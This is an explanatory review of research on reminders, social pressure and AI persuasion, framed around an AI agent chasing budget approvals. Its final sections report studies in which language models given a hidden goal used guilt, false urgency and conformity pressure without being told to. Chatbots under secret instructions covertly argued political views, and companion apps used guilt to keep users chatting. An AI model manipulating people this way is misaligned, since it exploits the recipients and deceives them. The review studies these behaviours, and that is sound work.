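In a 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos argued that selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap. The typical group in a journal trial had 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect much below six points, while the typical government group had about 10,000. In the journals, trials whose best result was just above the threshold for statistical significance outnumbered those just below it by more than four to one, and DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. The government records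 showed no such imbalance around the threshold. The final version attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as more frequent in-person contact in the journal trials.

*Meaningless Means #2* (2022), by the same critics of the average for reminders, argues that the 8.7-point figure also mixes results that don't belong together. The government average mixes quite different nudges too, but nobody selected its trials by their outcome.

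In the government trials, nudges that included a reminder or a prompt to make a plan did better than most, with an average effect of 2.5 percentage points. Many of those messages also simplified a form or used some other technique, so the reminder may not account for the whole effect. An agent's follow-ups are closer to these emails and letters than to the face-to-face methods in the journals, so one to three points is a more sensible starting guess than nine. People who know the published research tend to guess too high. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the units' average, the median guess was 4 points. People who ran nudges for a living guessed about 2.

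### Reminders about flu shots, court dates and COVID-19 vaccines

Several large trials have tested reminders more directly. In autumn 2020, Katherine Milkman and colleagues texted Americans about flu shots in two "megastudies", which test many versions of a message against the same comparison group. The first, published in 2021, covered patients with a doctor's appointment, and the second, published in 2022, covered Walmart pharmacy customers. For *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah texted New Yorkers who had a summons for a minor offence. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses two trials from early 2021 in which UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system, reminded patients to book a COVID-19 vaccination.

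| Trial | People | Reminder | Comparison group | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu shot at a doctor's appointment | 47,306 | Texts in the days before, in 19 versions | Usual contact only | About 2 points more vaccinated, from about 42% |
| Flu shot at a pharmacy | 689,693 | Texts in 22 versions | No text | 2.0 points more vaccinated, from 29.4% |
| Court appearance | More than 20,000 | Three texts before the date | No text | About 8 points fewer missed court, from about 38% |
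| COVID-19 vaccine, first reminder | 187,134 | One text soon after an invitation | Invitation only | 2.8 points more vaccinated at UCLA |
| COVID-19 vaccine, second reminder | 149,720 | A further text about a week later | No further text | 0.8 points more vaccinated at UCLA |

These samples are too large for the averages to be the kind of fluke that distorts small trials. The wording made some difference. The best messages in both flu studies told people that a shot was reserved or waiting for them. In the doctor's-appointment study, the best version added four to five points. The best court message warned that missing the date could lead to an arrest warrant and helped people plan how to get there. It reduced missed appearances from about 38% to 28%.

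About 71% of the pharmacy customers who received no text did not get a flu shot there. A text changed the outcome for roughly one in 35 of the customers who would otherwise not have gotten one there, compared with about one in five of the people who would otherwise have missed court. A likely reason is that most people with a court date don't want to be arrested, so those who miss it have often forgotten or confused the details. Someone who skips a flu shot may not want one, or may get it somewhere else.

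Fishbane, Ouss and Shah also found that members of the public saw missing court as more deliberate than people working in criminal justice did. A head of finance could similarly mistake a colleague's silence for a deliberate choice and send a stern message when a plain one would have been enough.

### Effects that last and effects that only move

A reminder can appear to work when it only changes where or when people act. In the first UCLA trial, a reminder raised the vaccination rate at UCLA by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. But when Saccardo and colleagues counted vaccinations anywhere in California, the four-week increase was 1.0 point. After eight weeks it was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. Most of the people who responded would have got a vaccine elsewhere or a few weeks later without the reminder.

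This was an unusual period because vaccines were scarce at first and many people were looking for one. The drop may be smaller for something people put off indefinitely. But the pharmacy megastudy counted only shots given at Walmart, so some of its 2.0 points may also have come from people who would otherwise have gotten the shot elsewhere.

An effect that disappears after eight weeks is disappointing in public health, but someone chasing a deadline may only want the act done sooner. If a colleague approves a budget on Thursday instead of the following Tuesday, the head of finance has got what they wanted, even though the same number of budgets eventually get approved. A measure of the follow-up's influence therefore has to record timing as well as the final result, and should also record what the colleague put off to make time.

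Habits are harder to change than single acts. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programmes combined text reminders and planning with small rewards. About 45% significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best one gave a bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8%, or about four programmes, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, and with 54 tests, two or three would be expected to show one by chance. Because rewards came with the texts, the study doesn't show what the reminders achieved by themselves.

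Other interventions fade more slowly. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, found that environmental nudges still had significant effects up to 60 days after they ended, though the effects weakened with time. Regular letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' still had an effect years after they stopped, though it shrank by 10% to 20% a year. Those households had received many letters and may have formed habits or bought better appliances. A budget approval is a single act, so its persistence isn't in doubt, but if an agent reminds a colleague every month, approvals might stop arriving on time as soon as the reminders end.

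### People who forgot and people who are unwilling

Reminders are more helpful to people who forgot to act than to people who decided not to, which may explain why the effects of reminders vary so much. Saccardo and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

In a first analysis of 123 earlier trials, the share of the comparison group who acted without a nudge served as a rough measure of how willing people were. Nudges had small effects where hardly anyone acted unprompted. The effects grew as this share rose to about 30%, then levelled off or declined, perhaps because most people in very willing groups had already acted. This evidence is only suggestive, because the trials differed in many other ways and a low share may mean that the action was difficult, not that people objected to it.

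The UCLA trials allow a fairer test, since everyone in each trial could receive the same kind of text. Both reminders worked better on patients who had received a flu shot in one of the previous two seasons than on those who hadn't. They also worked better in counties that voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020, where people were generally keener on the vaccine. In Republican-leaning counties the reminders had little or no effect. A county's vote is only a rough indicator of an individual patient's views, but both comparisons suggest that the reminders worked better on people who were already inclined to get vaccinated.

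These results are mostly reassuring about the budget agent. If they carry over, a plain reminder will mainly speed up colleagues who were going to approve anyway and won't sway the sceptical ones. Saccardo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the worry that nudges push people into choices they don't want. But an agent judged by how many approvals it gets has a reason to go beyond plain reminders, because reminders work least on the people who remain after the first round.

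New information sometimes influences people whom a reminder doesn't. In the NUDGE-FLU trial, published in 2023, Niklas Johansen and colleagues assigned 964,870 older Danes to receive one of nine electronic letters or none. A letter explaining that the flu vaccine may protect the heart gave people a reason to change their minds, which raised vaccination slightly, by 0.9 percentage points from 80.1%. The effect was larger among people who hadn't been vaccinated the year before.

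### Whether a second or fifth message adds anything

The second UCLA reminder added 0.8 points, less than a third of what the first had added. The second trial included only patients who still hadn't booked or received a vaccine, so many of those willing to get vaccinated had already left the group. The smaller effect may reflect who was left rather than how people react to a second reminder, so the two results don't show how much the effect shrinks with each message.

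To isolate the effect of an extra message, researchers have to randomly assign people to get one message or two, as the Danish trial did. People sent a plain letter and then the same letter again 14 days later had a vaccination rate 0.7 percentage points higher than people sent no letter. The plain letter sent once was among the seven versions that made no statistically clear difference. This suggests that the repeat helped, although the two effects may be similar even if only one was statistically significant.

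In the pharmacy megastudy, versions that sent reminders on more than one day also generally did better, and the best version sent two texts three days apart. But the versions differed in wording too, so the extra text may not have caused the whole improvement.

There is less evidence on sending people more messages, and some of it suggests that more messages don't work better. In a trial published in 2011, Cristian Pop-Eleches and colleagues assigned 431 people in Kenya who had recently started HIV treatment to receive daily text reminders, weekly reminders or none for 48 weeks. Among those who got weekly texts, 53% took at least 90% of their medicine, compared with 40% of those who got none. Daily texts produced no clear improvement. The researchers suggested that people stop noticing a message that arrives every day. The groups were small enough that the trial could have missed a modest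 benefit from daily texts, but it gave no sign that they worked better than weekly ones.

Those patients had to take a new dose each day, whereas the budget colleague has one approval to give. None of these trials sent people five messages in a week about a single request that they kept ignoring. The closest evidence supports sending a second reminder after a few days to people who haven't replied, but it gives no reason to expect much from a fifth unless it uses a different method.

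Counting who acted also doesn't show whether a second text reminded people or wore down their resistance. In the UCLA trials, it more likely reminded them. Patients could ignore a text from the hospital without consequences, and the second reminder, like the first, worked best on people who had shown they were willing to be vaccinated. A colleague who ignores the finance department's agent can't be as sure that there will be no consequences.

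### Differences between these trials and an agent's follow-ups

The researchers fixed their messages in advance. They might test 22 versions, but thousands of patients received the same text, and the system didn't read their replies and try something else. An agent can look at a colleague's calendar, notice that the last two messages failed and change its approach. Tailoring could make a follow-up more effective, by answering the colleague's objection, or more intrusive. We can't tell which from trials with fixed texts, so their small average effects are not an upper limit on what an agent could do.

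These reminders came from hospitals, pharmacies and courts, and people expect such messages from them. In the doctor's-appointment study, texts worked better when they matched what patients expected from their healthcare provider. An agent writing for the head of finance has less authority than a court, though it has more influence over the reader's working life than a pharmacy does. The third and fourth budget messages are more like mailings that threaten to tell people's neighbours whether they voted than like any of these reminders.

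Most of the acts encouraged in these experiments also benefited the person who performed them. A vaccinated patient is less likely to fall ill, and a defendant who appears in court avoids a warrant. Many recipients presumably welcomed the reminder. When a follow-up serves the user and takes up the recipient's time, fewer recipients are already willing to act, and the results from Saccardo and colleagues suggest that a plain reminder would then achieve less.

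The trials recorded whether people did something because, for a vaccination, there was little else to record. The vaccine works as well in a patient who was badgered into it as in one who was eager. But a budget approval is worth much less if the person giving it hasn't read the figures.

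## What pressure and reminders cost the people who receive them

Counting how many people act on a message doesn't separate those who were glad of it from those who gave in. Researchers have tried to tell these groups apart in a few experiments. In some they increased the pressure in steps, in others they gave people a way to avoid a request and recorded who took it, and in one they asked households how much they would pay to keep getting letters. Together, the results suggest that a message can change behaviour as intended and still leave many recipients worse off.

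### Mailings that exposed who had voted

For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer sent one letter each to about 80,000 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary. All four versions of the letter told people to do their civic duty and vote, but they differed in how much they exposed the recipient's voting to scrutiny. Another 99,999 households got no letter.

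| Mailing | What it contained | Turnout | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.7% | – |
| Civic Duty | A plain reminder to vote | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Hawthorne | A notice that researchers would check who voted, with a promise not to reveal it | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with an update to follow after the election | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Neighbors | The neighbours' records as well, with an update to follow | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

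Each household got one letter, so repetition doesn't explain the differences. Neither does lying, because whether someone voted is public information in Michigan, though their choice of candidate is not. It wasn't obvious that exposing whether people voted would raise turnout, since heavy-handed messages sometimes backfire. In earlier research, people told not to litter had littered more than people told nothing.

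Gerber and colleagues describe the decision with a formula. A person votes if:

pB + β₁D + απ + β₃πD > C

The first term is the chance p that one vote decides the election, multiplied by B, how much the result matters to the voter. D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting. The letters mainly raised π, the chance that other people find out whether the person voted, and α measures how much that matters to the voter. The remaining term, β₃πD, allows exposure to strengthen or weaken the voter's sense of duty.

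The Michigan letters worked about equally well on frequent and infrequent voters, so the estimate of β₃ was about zero. But the plain vaccine reminders at UCLA worked best on people who were already inclined to act. Exposure may therefore move people who don't respond to a reminder. However, past voting is only a rough guide to someone's sense of duty, and everyone in the Michigan sample had voted in 2004.

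We can't tell from turnout whether απ represents pride or shame. Someone who liked the idea of neighbours seeing a good record may have enjoyed the letter, but someone who voted only to avoid embarrassment would have been better off without it. Many people who got the Neighbors letter phoned the number on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list, though Gerber and colleagues don't say how many. They report that the letter cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing. A campaign that considered only votes per dollar would choose the letter that exposed people most.

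The budget agent's third message uses the same kind of pressure. Copying in the manager makes it almost certain that someone who matters to the colleague will learn of the delay.

### Households that stayed away from the door

Researchers can test whether people comply willingly by letting them avoid being asked. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied fundraisers' visits to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. The fundraisers collected either for a respected local children's hospital or for an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier, usually giving the hour of the visit, and some flyers had a "do not disturb" box to tick.

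People who enjoy giving can be expected to try to be home, or to donate some other way if they can't be, while those who give only because refusing is unpleasant can be expected to stay away. About 41% of households opened the door when they had received no flyer. The plain flyer reduced that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%.

The plain flyer didn't change how many people gave, perhaps because keen donors stayed in while reluctant ones stayed away. The box reduced the share who gave by 28% for the hospital, from about 7%, and by 40% for the research centre, from about 5%. Almost all the lost gifts were for $10 or less. Only one household donated by post or online.

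To put a price on the discomfort of refusing, DellaVigna and colleagues combined these results with a second experiment, which offered people different payments for answering surveys. Their model assumes that the discomfort shrinks steadily as the gift grows and disappears at $10:

discomfort = S × (10 − gift)

Refusing the hospital outright cost an estimated $3.75, so S is about 0.375, and each dollar given removes 37.5 cents of discomfort. Suppose a resident gets 70 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar donated. If nobody asks, the resident gives nothing, because a dollar is worth more than 70 cents. If a fundraiser comes to the door, giving $10 leaves the resident $3 worse off, while refusing leaves them $3.75 worse off. The resident therefore gives, and the charity records a $10 donation even though the resident would have preferred not to be asked.

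DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that about half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. Averaged over every household contacted, a visit for the hospital cost residents $1.10 and raised 24 cents after the fundraiser's wages. A visit for the research centre cost residents 44 cents and raised nothing after wages. These amounts depend on the assumed distribution of generosity across the population. Under other assumptions, refusing the hospital cost from about $2.40 to $5.00, but the average household was still worse off.

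Pressure explains the results better than two alternatives. If the flyer had made the charities look less reputable, large gifts should have fallen too. Residents who wanted to donate without spending time on the doorstep could have done so online, but practically nobody did.

Refusing a survey cost people an estimated $6.20, more than refusing either charity. A budget reminder is more like the survey than the charity requests, because it is a request for time and attention rather than money.

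DellaVigna and colleagues expected similar results for other high-pressure appeals, such as phone drives, and weaker results for letters. An agent's follow-up is also written, but it is harder to ignore unnoticed because both the agent and the head of finance can see who hasn't replied.

### Shoppers who used another entrance

People may avoid a doorstep visit because it takes time or because they don't open the door to strangers. *Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) studies a setting where those reasons matter less. Over four days in December 2009, volunteers rang bells to collect donations for the Salvation Army, a charity, at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. In some periods they only rang the bell, and in others they also tried to make eye contact and said "please give today".

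When a bell ringer stood at one door, asking shoppers aloud to give raised the number of givers by 55% and the money collected by 69%, but it also reduced traffic through that door by about a third. Bell ringers who didn't speak had almost no effect on where people walked, despite their loud bells and bright red aprons, so shoppers were avoiding having to respond to a person.

Most of those who changed doors probably wouldn't have given anything. They took a longer route to avoid saying no. The detour was about 70 feet and cost a typical shopper only around eight cents' worth of time. But Andreoni and colleagues estimated that avoiding and refusing together made up 40% of the campaign's total cost to shoppers when bell ringers spoke at both doors. The rest was donations, the only part that a record of donations would show.

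The experiment had a serious flaw because the researchers didn't realise that shoppers could also get in through a recycling area around the corner. They had to infer how many used that entrance from the shortfall at the main doors. They later counted all three doors on days with no bell ringers and found no ordinary traffic pattern that could explain the shortfall. A team that included Trachtman repeated the experiment with another charity in Anchorage, Alaska. They also found avoidance, though less of it, and it stopped when the temperature fell to 0°F.

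Avoidance doesn't prove that giving harmed anyone. Andreoni and colleagues think that a spoken request stirs sympathy and that people who know this about themselves avoid being asked, much as a dieter avoids chocolate cake. Such a person might be happy to have given today and still not want to be asked every day. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether the campaign did more good than harm.

Both explanations imply that some reluctant people comply with a request only when it is hard to avoid. The budget agent's colleague can't easily avoid the reminders, because they arrive in the mailbox that the colleague needs for everything else. The colleague will therefore give some approvals that they would have avoided if that had been easy.

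An employer could estimate how many approvals the agent gets through pressure by copying the Chicago design. It would give a randomly chosen half of its staff a button that stops the reminders, then compare the two halves. If fewer approvals came from people with the button, the gap would be a rough upper limit, because some people would press the button and then forget to respond.

### Reminder emails and unsubscriptions

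Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, used email unsubscribes to measure how much reminders annoy people. They worked with DanChurchAid, a Danish charity, which emailed an appeal to 17,391 past donors and sent a reminder to a randomly chosen half of them a week later.

| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Gave | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
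| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The reminder brought in about 16 more donors and lost about 132 more subscribers, or about eight for every extra donor. The rise in unsubscribing is far too big to be chance, but the evidence on donors is weaker. If the reminder had done nothing, a gap in donors that large would still appear by chance about once in 15 trials.

If the charity had recorded only donations, the reminder would have looked like a modest success. The same problem affects any trial that measures a message only by whether people do what it asks. Among those who don't comply, the trial can't distinguish people who were upset by the message from people who never noticed it.

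Part of the rise in unsubscribing could reflect a second chance to click the unsubscribe link. A later experiment with about 43,500 past donors avoided this problem by sending everyone one email. Some people read that the charity wrote about once a month, and others read that they would get only one message in the next three months. The promise of fewer emails reduced unsubscribing from 0.49% to 0.30% and made no clear difference to donations. It seems that some people unsubscribe because of the messages they expect to get, and that promising fewer can keep them subscribed.

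Damgaard and Gravert also estimated the annoyance in money. Each email cost a recipient who didn't give about $2.35, or roughly three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage. The reminder greatly benefited those who gave, but they were only about 1.5% of recipients in a typical month. On average, an email left recipients about 30 cents worse off, while the charity gained about 18 cents after allowing for the future gifts it lost.

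The $2.35 figure is probably the least reliable part of the study. It rests on the assumption that subscribers weigh a year of annoying emails against the satisfaction of gifts those emails might prompt. Someone who unsubscribes without thinking about future giving may be much less annoyed than the figure implies. The estimated net effect on donors also changed between versions of the paper. In their 2018 article, Damgaard and Gravert concluded that ignoring the hidden costs overstates the benefit to donors tenfold, which implies a small benefit remained.

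### What people would pay to keep getting messages

Unsubscribing identifies people who dislike a message but shows little about how much everyone else values it. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured both for home energy reports, the letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. After a utility in New York State sent households some introductory reports, the researchers asked those households to choose between different sums of money with and without further reports.

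A household that prefers a $9 cheque and more reports to a $10 cheque and no reports must value the reports at a dollar or more. One that prefers $9 without reports to $10 with them would give up at least a dollar to avoid them. Allcott and Kessler designed the choices so that people did best by answering honestly.

Most households valued further energy reports, but a sizeable minority would rather not have received them, even for free. Overall, the reports made society better off. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, organisations often decide whether to expand a programme like this by comparing its running cost with the value of the energy saved. That comparison leaves out burdens on recipients, such as time spent adjusting thermostats or guilt about using more than their neighbours. In their working paper, Allcott and Kessler found that traditional evaluations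 overstated the gains by a factor of 3.7.

These results support the view that many people value reminders and would pay for them, which is a fair reply to the worries about pressure. The Danish experiment is consistent with this, since more than 96% of the people who got the charity's reminder stayed on the list, though some may just have deleted the message. The New York defendants who remembered their court date because of a text avoided a warrant. A permission scheme that treated every follow-up as a burden would make it harder to help people like them.

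But recipients disagreed about the reports, which the average does not show. Allcott and Kessler estimated that choosing households by their predicted benefit would double the gains from the reports. An agent could target its reminders more simply, by asking each colleague how often they want to hear from it. Fewer recipients would be likely to pay for a budget reminder than for an energy report, because the reminder mostly helps the head of finance, while the report helps people with their own bills.

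### Alerts that people stop reading

Repeated messages can also make people stop paying attention. This problem, called alert fatigue, is familiar in hospitals, where record systems interrupt doctors with alerts about drug interactions and overdue tests. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

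Ancker and colleagues observed ordinary practice and did not assign reminders at random. A repeated alert often concerns something the clinician has already considered and rejected, so part of the decline may reflect good judgement rather than fatigue. Either way, the later reminders achieved less and still took time to dismiss.

The timing of messages matters as well as their number. In 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues published a two-week experiment with 237 smartphone users. People whose notifications came in three batches a day felt more attentive and in a better mood than those who got them as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. An agent that gathered its requests into one daily message might therefore annoy colleagues less than one that sent them throughout the day or sent none.

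Many office workers have little attention to spare. Microsoft reported in 2025 that the average worker using its software received 117 emails a day and 153 chat messages each weekday. Sending one more reminder takes an agent's user almost no effort, but the colleague still has to read it or decide not to. A colleague who has learned to skip the finance agent's reminders may also skip its warning that the budget contains an error.

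## What experiments show when the sender is an AI

Results from fixed messages sent by institutions don't apply straightforwardly to AI senders. In open conversation, AI systems have changed more minds and raised more money than skilled people have. But a caller with an obviously synthetic voice collected less money from late borrowers than human callers did, and a chatbot that slipped arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks hardly changed people's opinions. AI seems good at giving reasons but less reliable at making people feel obliged, although the evidence from debt collection is mixed.

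### Debt collectors with synthetic voices

Chasing a late payment resembles chasing a late approval, because in both cases the recipient already owes something and the sender wants one specific act. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2021 to 2023 from a Chinese online lender that had both AI and human callers. The AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven types and answered from prepared scripts, so it was much cruder than a current language model.

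The lender's rules created two comparisons. In the first, debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) stayed with the AI permanently, while slightly larger ones went to human callers by the sixth day. Thirty days after the due date, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the humans. After a year, the gap was 5 points.

In the second experiment, the lender randomly split borrowers who had larger debts and were late for the second time into two equal groups. Humans called one group from the start, while the AI called the other for four days before humans took over. At the end of the four days, the AI's group had repaid 12 points less. The human callers then narrowed the gap to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also one to two points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

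Borrowers' promises may be part of the explanation. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay than to promise a human. They were also less likely to keep a promise to the AI. Those who had promised a human were 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of that day, even though human callers accepted promises to pay the next day and the AI did not. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not think they owe a machine anything, or may find it less unpleasant to let one down. In the first comparison, the AI eventually did almost as well as human callers with borrowers who had good credit, perhaps because those borrowers mainly needed reminding.

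The human callers also phoned borrowers' emergency contacts, typically parents and colleagues, much more often than the AI did. This method is similar to the third budget message. In April 2022 the lender stopped making any of these calls before the fifth day, and the AI's shortfall through day four fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the drop suggests that involving a third person had been getting some borrowers to pay.

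On the small debts, the AI kept calling almost twice a day for a year, long after human callers had eased off, and Choi and colleagues think this persistence may have helped it catch up. Human callers who generally made more calls per borrower did not clearly collect more on the first day of calling, but those who left less time between calls did collect slightly more.

The lasting harm from a few days of AI calls is harder to interpret. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person also paid less at first, but that difference soon disappeared. The AI may therefore have done lasting harm that a weak human caller doesn't. But even the weaker human callers were far more effective than the AI, so Choi and colleagues can't rule out that an equally ineffective person would have caused the same harm.

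### Whether people know that the caller is an AI

Other debt-collection experiments found the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments with a loan-collection firm whose AI agents did not disclose that they were AI. The agents collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the emotion they displayed suited the situation, but had no such advantage when it didn't.

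Disclosure may explain the difference, since the Chinese borrowers could hear that they were talking to a machine, but so may differences in the firms, the software and the borrowers. A 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues isolates the effect of disclosure better. AI callers sold loan renewals as successfully as proficient human callers, but their success rate fell by 80% if they began by saying they were AI. Unlike most reminders about an overdue budget, though, these calls made an attractive offer.

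Recipients may like AI follow-ups for the same reason that those follow-ups work less well, which is that they cause less embarrassment. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared how 3,514 people in 11 European countries reacted to scripted calls from human and AI collectors. Participants felt less judged by the AI, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. If embarrassment is part of what makes people pay, an AI collector would be expected to collect less. An employer might accept a few late approvals in return for less embarrassing reminders.

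The budget agent falls between these cases. The colleague knows that software wrote the message and that the head of finance is behind it, so ignoring the agent may feel more like ignoring a person than ignoring the lender's synthetic voice did.

### One conversation against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against human persuaders in text chats with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The first three of its four experiments measured agreement with British policies on a 100-point scale. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

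The fourth experiment measured real donations to Save the Children. Each participant chatted for about ten minutes with a canvasser or with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

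AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they think, at least when the act is cheap and quick. Giving up part of an unexpected pound is much easier than repaying a debt or checking a budget. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they found no clear remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

The AI's advantage in the opinion experiments seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An agent that sends a two-line reminder has little of this advantage. One that answers each of a colleague's objections with several paragraphs has more of it, and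 the colleague may not have time to check them all.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which partners had made things up. A colleague who reads that everyone else has approved could check with the others, but these results give little reason to expect the message itself to make them suspicious.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

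A follow-up is usually short and may be one of many, so a single ten-minute conversation is a poor model for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide the best available test of slow, repeated influence. They built a chatbot similar to the popular ones and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then divided the voters at random into three groups for eight more weeks:

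- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert effect was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation was about 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

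One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. An agent that sends follow-ups wouldn't have this problem, because it can start the conversation itself.

The other reason probably does apply to follow-ups. Even people who received a covert argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for the lack of a full argument, since users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings but were no more persuaded.

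Still, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they hadn't cut down their use during the experiment, so a company that tracked only activity would have missed this reaction.

Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy and did not ask participants to act. They also told the chatbot to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only if it fit. An agent chasing a response has the opposite instructions, to say what it wants and keep asking until the person acts. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the fear that an agent's passing remarks will gradually reshape its user's beliefs, but much weaker evidence about whether a fifth request for the same approval will succeed.

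### Guilt, fear and other manipulative wording

An agent can start manipulating people without being told to. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a particular investment. In one version they told it to use manipulative techniques. In another they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards that argued for one side and had no contact with the model.

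The researchers used a second model to check the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first model's replies when that model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The head of finance who tells an agent to get approvals by Friday is also giving it a goal without saying how to reach it.

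More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. On policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign a petition, with no clear difference between the versions. On finance, both led more people to put their own bonus money into the investment they had settled on. On health, neither version clearly changed what people did. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

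Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while casting doubt on the person's surroundings or disparaging other groups was associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they suggest that the fifth budget message could be both unpleasant and ineffective. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, but a permission scheme that counted only what recipients did would not count a failed guilt trip.

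### Companion apps that respond to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many make more money the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, a hook or another emotional tactic to keep the user there, and the rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used such tactics, which shows that a companion app can work without them.

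De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these tactics by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot then gave one of six replies, and people could leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
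|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it hasn't had an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people writing, but much of what they wrote was an attempt to end the conversation. In a sample of these conversations, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Curiosity explained much of the extra writing after the hint, anger explained some of it after every tactic, and guilt and enjoyment explained none. An agent rewarded for getting replies would have been rewarded for all of these messages, including those telling it to stop.

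The hint kept people longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. An employer who waited for complaints about its agent would therefore hear about the clingy messages but might never hear about messages like the hint. However, the quitting figures are based on what people predicted they would do after reading an imagined exchange, so they are a rough guide to real complaints.

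Many people were also polite to the chatbot as they left, even when it had just tried to stop them. This seems at odds with the Chinese borrowers, who readily broke their promises to a machine. The likely reason is that a courteous reply takes a few seconds, while keeping a promise to pay takes money. If so, an agent could easily get a polite "I'll look at it today" from a colleague and still not get the approval.

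### Reminders that AI writes or times

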